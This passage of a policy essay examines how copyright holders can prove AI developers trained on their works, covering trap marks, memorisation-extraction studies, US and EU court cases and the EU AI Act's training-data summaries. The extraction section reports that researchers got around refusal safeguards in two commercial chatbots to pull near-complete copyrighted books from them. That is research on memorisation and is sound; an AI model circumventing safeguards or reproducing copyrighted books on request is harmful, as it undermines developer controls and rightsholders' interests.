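| Random code or watermark | The claimant chose it at random, and it could reach the model only through the claimant's text |
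| Ordering test | The published order was arbitrary |

A claimant can ensure much of what the random code requires itself before publication, but the first four methods depend on facts about the texts or the developer that the claimant may be unable to check.

### How marks fail

A developer can remove a mark without meaning to. Meeus and colleagues hid such a mark, called a trap, in an invisible part of a web page and confirmed that Apache Nutch, Common Crawl's crawling software, collected it. But the trap must also survive the developer's filters. They argued in 2024 that most developers removed only duplicate documents, because searching for repeated passages took a lot of computation. Olmo 3's developers have since removed repeated passages as well, and a trap that appears a thousand times is a repeated passage.

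Shilov and colleagues suggest getting past such filters by planting slightly different versions of a trap instead of exact copies. They measured the effect of copies with a tenth of the tokens replaced. If that effect holds at scale, about 1,600 of these altered copies would work as well as 1,000 exact ones.

A developer that knows about a mark can remove it, for example by converting lookalike characters back to ordinary letters. Rewriting articles as synthetic data would probably remove a random code too. A failure to detect a mark is therefore weak evidence that the developer did not use the work.

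The biggest limit of these methods is that the claimant must plant the mark before the developer collects the text. The methods therefore cannot test works that developers have already copied, including those at issue in the current lawsuits, unless the works happen to contain random strings. For those works, the only other outside evidence that Zhang and colleagues consider sound is a model's word-for-word reproduction of a long, distinctive passage.

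## Reproduced text, documents and what courts have accepted as proof

Suppose a publisher's expert turns off a chatbot's web search and gives it the first two sentences of an article, and the chatbot writes the next three paragraphs exactly as the publisher printed them. A model that had never trained on those words would almost never produce them, so the expert doesn't need a held-out set to interpret the result. This technique, which researchers call extraction, works on only some training texts. In the leading court cases so far, claimants have relied mainly on admissions and the developers' own documents to establish that developers used their work.

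### Why chance can't explain a long match

The longer a passage is, the less likely a model is to write it by chance. If a model gave every correct token a probability of 0.5, it would write a particular 50-token passage (about 38 words) about once in 1.1 quadrillion attempts. Even at 0.9 per token, it would write the passage about once in 200 attempts.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, built a test on this arithmetic. They take 100 tokens from a book, give the model the first 50 and multiply the probabilities it assigns to the next 50:

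p = P(token 51, given tokens 1 to 50) × P(token 52, given tokens 1 to 51) × … × P(token 100, given tokens 1 to 99)

They count the passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1 percent. To reach that level, the model must give the correct tokens an average probability (geometric mean) of about 87 percent.

The researchers ran two sets of controls to check whether text from outside the training data could pass. The first used Phi 4, whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books. The only passages they could extract from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. The second used Meta's Llama models and four books published after the models' training had ended. Only copyright notices and popular quotations passed. For one of these books, the most likely of about 62,000 passages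 had a probability of roughly 1 in 10 quadrillion, 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold.

Matching text may have come from another site that quoted the publisher, so a publisher should test distinctive passages that nobody else has quoted. It should also limit its claim to the passages it recovers, since a model can reproduce one chapter of a book that its developer never had in full.

### Books in open models

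Cooper and colleagues ran the test on 14 open-weight models and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have used for training. They started a new passage about every ten characters, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They calculated how much of each book fell within passages a model could complete.

The table compares the first Harry Potter book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who is suing Meta. All three models were trained on Books3, which contains both books. The columns give the share of each book that the model would reproduce, 50 tokens at a time, with a probability of at least 1 percent or at least 50 percent.

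| Model | Harry Potter, 1% | Harry Potter, 50% | *Sandman Slim*, 1% | *Sandman Slim*, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised so much of the Harry Potter book that the researchers could generate a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages from the first few words. The copy scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

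Most of the 200 books looked more like *Sandman Slim*. Llama 3.1 70B could complete only about 0.6 percent of random passages from Books3, even though it had memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. A copyright claim concerns particular works, and an average is a poor guide to any one book. Developers nonetheless sometimes cite low averages like this as evidence that memorisation is a rare fault.

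Models of similar size also differed in how much they memorised. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49 percent of *The Alchemist*, a novel by Paulo Coelho, compared with about 6 percent for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 4 percent for DeepSeek's V1 67B. Within the Llama family, newer versions typically memorised more than older ones of the same size. Cooper and colleagues attribute such differences partly to choices in training, such as how thoroughly a developer removes duplicates from the data.

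### Books in commercial models

The test for open models needs token probabilities, which most commercial services don't provide. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used only the models' text output. In August and September 2025, they tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models. They gave each model a short opening from a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request, but the researchers had to get around safeguards in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

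To avoid counting coincidences, they ignored any matching block of fewer than 100 words, allowing for small differences within a block. These are the results for the first Harry Potter book:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest block | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
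| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model and report the best run they found, so the results don't rank the models. Harry Potter was also unusually easy to extract. Although the researchers chose most of the books because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them heavily, most attempts recovered 10 percent or less. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, they recovered more than 94 percent of four books, two of which are still in copyright in the United States.

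As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tested a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cut-offs. None of the models could continue its opening. They also failed to continue the opening of *The Duchess War*, a 2012 book that is in Books3, so the test did not distinguish a book that may have been in the training data from one that almost certainly wasn't.

Some of the generated text repeated a book's plot and characters in different words. GPT-4.1 wrote a scene that closely followed the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, but none of the scene counted as extraction. A model could have learned the plot from reviews and fan pages, even though a reader might find such a scene damning.

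### Why a failed attempt proves nothing

A publisher that fails to extract its articles from a model has learned very little about whether the model trained on them. The model may have done so without memorising them, as Llama 3.1 70B did with nearly all of *Sandman Slim*.

The attempt may also have been too weak. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B when they prompted it with 50 tokens of the book, and nearly 80 percent when they used 800 tokens. An expert who had tried only short prompts would have badly underestimated what the model had memorised.

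Safeguards in commercial services can hide memorised text. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first Harry Potter chapter. Ahmed and colleagues note that it sometimes refused a request and later fulfilled an identical one, and that starting from other chapters could produce different memorised text. Developers have good reason to stop users from obtaining pirated books, but these safeguards also make it harder to find out what a model was trained on.

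Suppose that extraction succeeds for one in ten of the texts a developer trained on and never for a text it didn't train on. A successful extraction would then prove that the developer trained on the text. If the probability of training was 50 percent beforehand, a failed attempt would lower it only to about 47 percent. The true success rate for an ordinary news article may be well below one in ten.

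Developers change and withdraw their models, so a claimant who finds a long match should immediately record the full exchange, the date and the exact model version. Anthropic, for example, had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the Claude app by late November 2025, about two months after the experiments.

### What proved use in court

Bruni, in *Training on Trial*, counts nearly one hundred active American copyright lawsuits over generative AI as of March 2026. Most allege unauthorised training. Several also challenge what the models produce. Examples are Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes image generators, and The New York Times's case against OpenAI and Microsoft.

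Four disputes that have reached a ruling or a formal opinion show how differently the question of use can be settled:

| Case | What established use | What the output showed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GEMA v. OpenAI*, Germany | Both sides agreed on it | The models had memorised the lyrics | One year to the first judgment |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, United States | Internal documents, discovery and admitted downloads | The authors alleged no infringing output | Ten months to the fair-use ruling |
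| *Kadrey v. Meta*, United States | Undisputed downloads and internal documents | About 50 tokens at most | Filed in 2023, fair-use ruling in June 2025 |
| *Like Company v. Google*, EU | Nothing, in the Advocate General's view | No sign of training | Referred in April 2025, still undecided in late November 2026 |

GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. According to the law firm CMS, GEMA brought the claim on November 13, 2024, and the Munich Regional Court ruled on November 11, 2025. As Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* explains, both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics in training, but not on whether the models contained copies of them.

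GEMA showed that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics by asking ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words of a named song were, and comparing the answers with the originals. The judges ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. They also rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA had to point to specific data inside the model. The headnote to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), states more generally that a German court can find that a model has memorised a work by comparing the work with the model's answer to a simple prompt.

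This kind of proof is about as easy to get as any, and an outsider needs only a subscription to the service. But OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on the lyrics, so the judges did not have to decide whether output alone would have proved it. Lyrics are also a favourable case because they are short and appear on many websites, so a model is likely to have been trained on the same words many times. Output would seldom match articles from a news archive so clearly.

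The ruling is not final. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, describes it as a first-instance decision, and the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists an appeal as pending before Munich's higher regional court.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors relied on Anthropic's own files. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, June 23, 2025) draws on internal messages, testimony, the company's written answers and expert analysis of the books it had collected. One founder downloaded Books3 in early 2021 and, that June, at least five million books from Library Genesis, a pirate library. In 2022 the company added at least two million from another pirate collection. It later bought and scanned millions of printed books.

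The files made it possible to identify individual works. Most of the Books3 filenames identified the book, and the other two collections came with catalogues of titles and authors. An expert could therefore report that Anthropic had kept five pirated copies of *The Herd*, a novel by Andrea Bartz, and one of *To Be a Friend Is Fatal*, by Kirk Wallace Johnson. Alsup found that at least one work by each author had gone through every stage, from the company's library to model training.

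The authors did not allege that Claude had ever given users infringing copies of their books, and software filtered the models' output before it reached the public. Alsup assumed, as the authors contended, that the models had memorised the books, but his account of how Anthropic acquired and used them did not depend on that assumption.

Even so, the record was incomplete. Anthropic had handed over a spreadsheet showing which data was used to train various models, then took it back in April 2025. The two sides were still arguing over it when Alsup ruled. When the authors asked which library copies had been copied again for further uses, Anthropic objected that part of the question was too broad and said it could not count all its copying.

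These gaps hurt Anthropic because it carried the burden of proof. Fair use is a defence, so a developer that relies on it has to prove it. Anthropic had also asked for judgment without a trial, which gave it the burdens of both production and persuasion on that motion. Alsup wrote that "all deficiencies must be held against Anthropic". He could reach that result without a new rule for AI once the case had moved from whether the company copied the books to whether the copying was fair.

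Alsup ruled that training on the authors' books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, one of the largest settlements in American copyright litigation, according to Bruni. The authors had proposed a class that covered pirated works whether or not Anthropic had trained on them. According to the law firm Benesch, Anthropic admitted downloading works from the two larger pirate collections but argued that some downloads were partial. So the piracy claim required proof of a download, which is much easier to supply than proof of training.

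In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors, including Kadrey, Coates and Sarah Silverman, sued Meta over its Llama models. Two days after Alsup's order, Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California recorded in his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) that Meta did not dispute the basic claim of copying. Meta had downloaded Library Genesis and Anna's Archive, a compilation of pirate libraries, and added the books to its training data. The downloads contained at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books.

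Internal messages show why Meta wanted books. One employee wrote that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books". The documents also show that Meta considered spending up to $100 million on licences, had trouble negotiating them, and decided in spring 2023 to train on the pirated books after the question had gone to Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive.

Both sides also tested whether Llama would reproduce the books. Meta's expert could not get any Llama model to produce more than 50 tokens from them. The authors' expert got 50 tokens in 60 percent of tests on the model most prone to repeating text, and testified that Llama could not reproduce any significant percentage of the books. Chhabria therefore rejected the argument that Llama harmed the market by reproducing the books. He ruled for Meta on fair use, largely because the authors had presented no evidence that AI-written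 books would flood the market, which he considered their best argument.

If the authors had needed a model's output to prove that Meta used their books, many of them would have had no case. Cooper and colleagues extracted less than 0.4 percent of *Sandman Slim* from every model they tried, although Meta had trained on it. They found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of Coates's book. That doesn't necessarily contradict the experts in the case, since Cooper and colleagues looked for only 50 tokens at a time and used versions of the models without chatbot training. Meta had further trained its models not to repeat copyrighted text. A judge who hears only that a model produced 50 tokens at most may still underestimate how much it has memorised.

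Neither California judge needed a statistical test to decide whether the developer had copied the books. Later claimants have tried to combine both kinds of evidence. Baker Botts' *Out of the Shadow Library* (2026) describes a January 2026 complaint in which music publishers allege that Anthropic took their works from pirate libraries and that its model has memorised the works and can reproduce them on request.

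### A publisher without evidence

Like Company, which runs several Hungarian websites, is in much the same position as the publisher with 500 articles. It sued Google in Budapest, alleging that Google had trained its Gemini models on the websites' articles and that its chatbot had reproduced them for users. The Hungarian court sent four questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

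On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the European Union not to answer the training questions. His advice is independent, and the Court is free to reject it. The Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), gives two reasons. There was no evidence that Google had used Like Company's articles to train its models, and training is not an "online use" of press publications, the kind of use covered by the publishers' right in the case. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) therefore treats the questions as hypothetical. Better evidence of what Google trained on would have removed only the first objection.

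Szpunar did accept that the chatbot had presumably used the articles to answer users' questions, and he considered the two questions about its answers admissible. But Gemini can fetch web pages while it is answering, so a reply that closely matches an article may come from retrieval and does not by itself prove training.

At the hearing in March 2026, one judge asked Google's lawyers whether they accepted that a model might memorise text. According to Hong of Courthouse News, a lawyer for Google conceded that memorisation can't be ruled out completely in statistical systems but said there was no evidence that this model had reproduced specific articles. The European Copyright Society had already warned the Court that the case was "factually murky".

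Szpunar still gave his views on training, some of them provisional, in case they were useful. In late November 2026, Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology policy, still listed the case as under deliberation. If the Court follows his advice, its first generative AI case will end without a decision on training, partly because the publisher could not show that its articles were in the training data.

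*Bartz* and *Like Company* show that a gap in the evidence counts against the side that has to fill it. In *Bartz*, in California, missing records about training counted against the developer, because it was trying to prove a defence and the authors already had proof of copying. In *Like Company*, in Luxembourg, the missing evidence counted against the publisher. Bills proposed by some legislators would change the outcome in cases like the second.

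### Court-ordered disclosure as a rule

One option is to keep the current US system, under which developers may withhold their training data until a claimant sues and a judge orders them to hand over the relevant records. This amounts to a disclosure rule, and its great strength is accuracy. No outside test could have revealed that Anthropic held five pirated copies of Bartz's novel, or that there were 666 copies of the *Kadrey* authors' books. The evidence can also show where the developer got a book, whether it considered paying for it and who made the decision, none of which a model's behaviour could reveal.

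If a complete search of the developer's records for an article and its near-copies finds nothing, that is good evidence that the developer did not train on it. Failing to extract the article from the model is not good evidence of this.

Accuracy still depends on what the developer kept and agrees to hand over. Anthropic said it would be impractical even to estimate how many times it had copied each book. The dispute over its spreadsheet shows that the most useful record, a list of what went into each model, can also be the most contested. The sworn declaration in the Midjourney case reduces the risk of a selective answer, but it took months of negotiation.

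The slow pace of litigation is a serious weakness. The *Kadrey* plaintiffs sued in 2023, and Meta had released Llama 3 more than a year before Chhabria ruled. A claimant can spend two years proving what went into a model that few people still use, then have to start again with its successor.

Cost keeps out many claimants with good cases. They have to pay lawyers to obtain the records and experts to search them, and they may not know beforehand whether the search will find anything. American law partly offsets this, because a court can award up to $150,000 for each infringed work and a class action lets thousands of authors share the expense.

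Class actions are easier to base on documents than on model output. Cooper and colleagues argue that memorisation claims are poorly suited to class actions, because a model may have memorised one author's book and almost nothing of another's, or one book by an author and not the next. Each author would need separate proof. A list of downloaded files is the same kind of evidence for every author whose work is on it, which helps explain why the claim over Anthropic's pirated library could lead to a single settlement.

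Judges dismiss many claims at the first stage of a lawsuit, before the developer has to disclose its records. In *Kadrey*, all the original claims except direct copyright infringement failed early. The book authors had an advantage because their works were in Books3, a known collection with a searchable list of titles. Anyone could look up a book and then ask whether a developer had used the collection.

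The 500-article publisher starts with weaker evidence. It can check whether Common Crawl contains its pages, and according to Chhabria's order, about two-thirds of the training data for Llama 1 and 2 came from Common Crawl. A match might be enough to begin a case against Meta, but it would be much less useful against a developer that has never named its sources. With either developer, filtering could have removed the articles before training.

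Rulings help people who were not part of the lawsuit. Chhabria's fair use decision binds only the thirteen authors, but anyone can read in his order that Meta trained on books from Library Genesis. An author who finds their novel in that library now has a far stronger basis for a complaint than the first claimants did. But only the lawyers and experts see most of the underlying records, and the public may learn nothing from cases that settle early.

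Discovery also covers only what is relevant to the lawsuit. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* wanted to know about books, so nobody had reason to search the data for medical records, test questions or instructions for making weapons. A safety auditor who needs that information usually has no legal claim against the developer, so cannot ask a court for the records.

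## The EU's public summary of training content

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train them, whether or not anyone sues. These models can do many kinds of task, and they include the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The duty also covers open models that developers give away.

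Under recital 107, one of the numbered paragraphs that explain the Act's purpose, the summary should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, but it should also protect trade secrets and be "generally comprehensive" instead of "technically detailed". A developer can meet that standard by listing its main datasets and describing the rest in prose. Such a summary may not show whether a particular book was used, which is usually what an author wants to know.

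Developers must use the European Commission's standard form, called the template. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (July 24, 2025) contains the form and the reasons for its design. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, drew up the form after a consultation with more than 430 responses.

### What the form covers

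The first part identifies the developer and the model and gives the overall amount of data. For text, the developer ticks one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The cutoffs are 1 million and 1 billion images for image data, and 10,000 and 1 million hours for audio and video. The developer also gives the date when it last collected data and describes the languages and types of content.

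The size bands are too broad to be very useful. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compared 11 summaries in July 2026. For text, six were in the top band, five in the middle and none in the lowest. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and a 3-billion-parameter open model from Hugging Face were both in the top band.

The second part covers the sources of the data, and the third covers how the developer processed it.

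| Part of the form | What the developer must give | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | A name and link for each large dataset, and a general description of the others | Names of smaller datasets |
| Licensed datasets | Whether it has licences from rightsholders, and for which media | Names of the licensors and the works |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if they are publicly known, and a general description of the rest | Names that are not publicly known |
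| Crawled websites | Crawler names, purposes and behaviour, collection dates, kinds of website, and the top 10 percent of domain names | The other domains, and all individual pages |
| User data | Whether it trained on users' prompts or on data from its other services, and which services | How much it used |
| Synthetic data | Names of any models on the market that generated the data, and information about other models it used | The texts those models worked from |
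| Other sources | A description, for example of scanned books or answers written by contractors | Individual works |
| Processing | Steps to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content | Filters meant to make the model more capable |

The developer has to name a public dataset only if it is "large", meaning more than 3 percent of all the public data the developer used for a medium such as text. For a developer with 10 trillion tokens of public text, the cut-off would be 300 billion tokens. Books3, the pirated collection in the American lawsuits, would fall far below that. At 100,000 tokens per book, its nearly 200,000 books come to about 20 billion tokens, or 0.2 percent of the total. The developer could cover it with a general description of its smaller datasets, so an author searching the summary for "Books3" would not find it.

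The rule for crawled websites is more demanding. The developer must list the top 10 percent of the domain names it crawled (such as example.com), ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized firms must list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. If a crawl covered 2 million domains, a large company would have to list 200,000 and a small one only 1,000.

Even a complete list would cover only pages that the developer crawled itself or had someone crawl on its behalf. Common Crawl belongs under public datasets, so a website whose pages the developer got from Common Crawl need not be on the list.

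The Commission's wording also leaves room for argument. In its notice, it describes the list as a summary in "summarised narrative form", but a footnote and the form itself call for domain names. A developer that described types of website without naming any could cite the notice in its defence, though the form's instructions are hard to read that way. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* also reports uncertainty about the scope of the 10 percent rule.

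The summary's part on synthetic data has no field for the texts a model rewrote. If a developer used a model to turn a newspaper's articles into quiz questions, it would name the model there but not the newspaper.

The summary covers every stage of training, from pretraining to post-training. It doesn't have to cover pages that a chatbot fetches to answer a question, unless the model learns from them.

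### Trade secrets, checks and fines

To protect trade secrets, the Commission did not require developers to disclose the exact mix of their data. It also asked for very little information about licensed data, reasoning that the rightsholders are parties to the contracts and already know about them. That makes sense for a newspaper that sold a licence, but a freelance writer whose articles were in the newspaper's archive may know nothing about the deal.

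The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers answer questions about websites not on the list. A rightsholder could ask whether a developer had scraped a particular domain and trained on protected works from it. For the publisher with 500 articles, the answer would be more useful than anything on the form.

The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly and request corrections. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission, citing recital 108, says the Office will not carry out a "work-by-work assessment" or check whether a developer used specific content. The publisher could complain to the Office that a summary had no list of domains, but the Office would not investigate whether the publisher's articles were in the training data. Regulators can obtain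 further documentation in confidence. The Act creates no presumption about a claimant's works if a summary is missing.

The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the AI Office has had the power to enforce it since August 2, 2026. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. They may leave gaps if information is unavailable or would take a disproportionate effort to retrieve, but must explain why. A developer that trains a model on more data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

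### Who has published a summary

The largest developers published almost nothing using the form for most of the first year. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), Open Future, a European think tank, looked at new models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral and found only short descriptions of their training data. OpenAI described GPT-5's data in a single sentence, which mentioned public information from the internet and information from partners, users, trainers and researchers. All three companies had signed a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, and Open Future argues that they accepted the duty by signing.

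For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz assessed the five documents they could find in January 2026. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Four were explicitly summaries, and the fifth was a Microsoft document with a similar structure. Since then, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, has kept a public list of summaries.

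According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv that month that they were working to understand the requirements, and Mistral did not respond. In March, Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not published any summaries.

Many more appeared as enforcement approached. Version 1 of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated July 30, three days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports the count as of August 7. By early December, the lab had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*. It believed that 46 other models needed a summary.

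The number of missing summaries is a preliminary estimate. Fourteen of the 46 models are Google's, and Google has published single summaries for whole families of models, so some of the 14 may not need their own. Other models may have summaries that the lab has not found. It found the pages for Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's summaries only by accident, and OpenAI linked to its summaries from a general help page about the AI Act.

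### How good the summaries are

The lab grades each summary on 242 metrics, most of them tied to a particular piece of information on the form, with separate metrics for the developer's name and contact details, for example. An evaluator gives each metric 0, 0.5 or 1, and important ones carry more weight. The lab combines the scores into two overall grades, transparency and usefulness. Transparency measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. Usefulness measures whether people can find it, understand it and act on it.

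This selection from the December list shows the range:

| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
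| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI scored above C+ on either measure. Small teams that train on public data did much better, so the form is not too hard to fill in.

Some of the contrast comes from differences in what the developers had to disclose. The makers of Apertus and SmolLM3 did not run crawlers, so they had no domains to list. Bria, whose image model used only licensed pictures, scored about 95 percent for usefulness in January. Yet the form requires so little detail about licensed data that an artist would learn almost nothing about whose pictures Bria used.

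The comparison is fairer for public datasets, which both groups used. The January assessment gave Apertus and SmolLM3 100 percent for usefulness on that part of the form. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) gave OpenAI 7.69 percent for GPT-5.5, mainly because OpenAI named only one large dataset, Common Crawl.

The grades also can't establish that a summary is true. The lab's evaluators work from published documents, so a developer could score well with an answer that was clear and complete but false. The grades aren't fully independent judgements either, because in the first assessments one researcher scored each summary and another then checked the scores.

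The gaps in the summaries are easier to verify. By August, most developers said they had used Common Crawl but did not specify a version. Common Crawl periodically publishes a new snapshot containing different pages, so a website owner can't tell which snapshots to search. No developer had named the websites it crawled, although the form explicitly requires domain names. Reddit had sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but the lab found nothing in Anthropic's summaries about which domains the company had scraped.

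Other answers were vague or missing. Anthropic wrote that it had collected "some data" up to a certain date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain measures to filter out illegal content. Mistral did not give the name of its crawler, which a website owner needs to block it. Maynard found that Google had answered only three of the six yes-or-no questions about its sources for Gemini 3 Pro.

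Few developers have answered these criticisms in detail. In January, Blankvoort and colleagues invited the four teams behind the explicit summaries to discuss the results. Only the Apertus team had responded by the time Blankvoort and colleagues wrote. It accepted the problems they had found and said it would take them into account in its next summary. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* promises to "keep strengthening our compliance approach" and calls for rules that are proportionate to risk. xAI has not signed the code of practice and says it honours opt-outs directly, according to Maynard.

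Open Future suggests two reasons for the companies' reluctance. They may have been waiting for someone else to publish first, since nobody could fine them until August 2026. They may also not want to show that they all trained on much the same public web, because nearly identical domain lists would give away few secrets and so weaken the case for withholding them. This remains a guess until developers publish the lists.

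### What the Commission has done

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that officials asked more than 30 companies how they were complying with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that these companies had not published the training data form or had not replied to informal questions about copyright. Some developers of the most advanced models also received questions about security.

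Virkkunen didn't name the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

A company that ignores such a request can expect a second one, and then a fine if it still does not answer. The Commission can also evaluate models itself or order a company to take specific steps. The AI Office has since launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers, which could matter a good deal because only an employee who has seen the data mix can say whether a summary is false.

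Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, says the Office took a very cooperative approach before August and sees the requests as a sign that it now expects developers to be prepared. More companies have published summaries since then. In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese developer whose summary the lab could find, but the December list also includes Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. Published summaries can still be incomplete, and the one OpenAI issued nine days after the first requests had no list of domains.

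### What one publisher can learn

That summary, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), is seven pages long and covers a model that OpenAI released in the EU on September 3, 2026. If the publisher with 500 articles suspects that OpenAI trained the model on its archive, it can search the summary for each route by which its articles might have reached the model.

OpenAI says the training data includes text from Common Crawl. The publisher can check whether its own pages are in the archive, but OpenAI does not say which snapshots it used or what it filtered out. If it kept one crawled page in eighty, the rate for Olmo 3, about six of the 500 articles would remain on average. The true number could be zero or all 500, because a filter can remove a whole website and OpenAI's filters may be very different from Olmo 3's.

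OpenAI's summary names the company's crawler, GPTBot, and links to a page with the internet addresses it uses. A publisher can search its server logs for those addresses. A match would show that GPTBot had visited, and OpenAI states that it uses GPTBot to collect content that may go into training. But OpenAI gives the collection period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, and the publisher may not have kept logs for that long.

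The form requires domain names, but OpenAI gives categories, including academic and technical repositories, government resources, document-sharing services, "community and general-interest sites" and "region-specific portals". The publisher's website might fall under either of the last two. OpenAI doesn't mention news sites, but this doesn't show that it left them out of its training data.

The form has a yes-or-no question about licences from rightsholders. OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and ticked it, explaining that its partnerships may include rights to display content to users or access to material that is not public, such as archives. A publisher knows whether it has signed such a deal, but it can't tell whether OpenAI got its articles from a company that resells news archives, because OpenAI says it obtained private datasets from third parties but doesn't name them.

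**Users and other models.** OpenAI may have trained on ChatGPT conversations if users' settings allowed it, and a subscriber could have pasted an article into one. OpenAI also generated synthetic data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed internal and third-party models. If any of these models was trained on the articles, the articles could have influenced GPT-6 Astra indirectly. The form calls for links to the earlier models' summaries, but OpenAI gives none.

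OpenAI says its crawler, GPTBot, is designed to respect a publisher's robots.txt instruction to stay out, and that it takes steps to apply such instructions to public datasets too. OpenAI does not say what it does with pages it collected before a website added the instruction.

The publisher can now quote OpenAI's statement that the company trained on Common Crawl, which would help the publisher draft a complaint if its pages are in the archive. It still has no evidence that OpenAI used any of its articles, the kind of evidence the Advocate General found missing in *Like Company*. It could ask OpenAI about its domain, as the Commission recommends, but the summary does not mention any way to do so.

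With Apertus, the same publisher could find out in an afternoon by searching the published datasets for its own text. The Apertus summary got good grades because the model's developers chose to train on data that other people can inspect. The EU could not make a company with private data do the same by requiring it to fill in a form.

A full list of domains would help the publisher more than anything else OpenAI could add. If the publisher found its website there, it would know that OpenAI had trained on at least some of its content. It would learn little from not finding it, because even the full list would leave out nine domains in ten and everything from Common Crawl.

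### California's AB 2013

California enacted a similar law, AB 2013, in September 2024, and developers have had to comply since January 1, 2026. They must post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites before they release a generative AI system, or a substantial update to one, to Californians. The law covers systems released since January 1, 2022.

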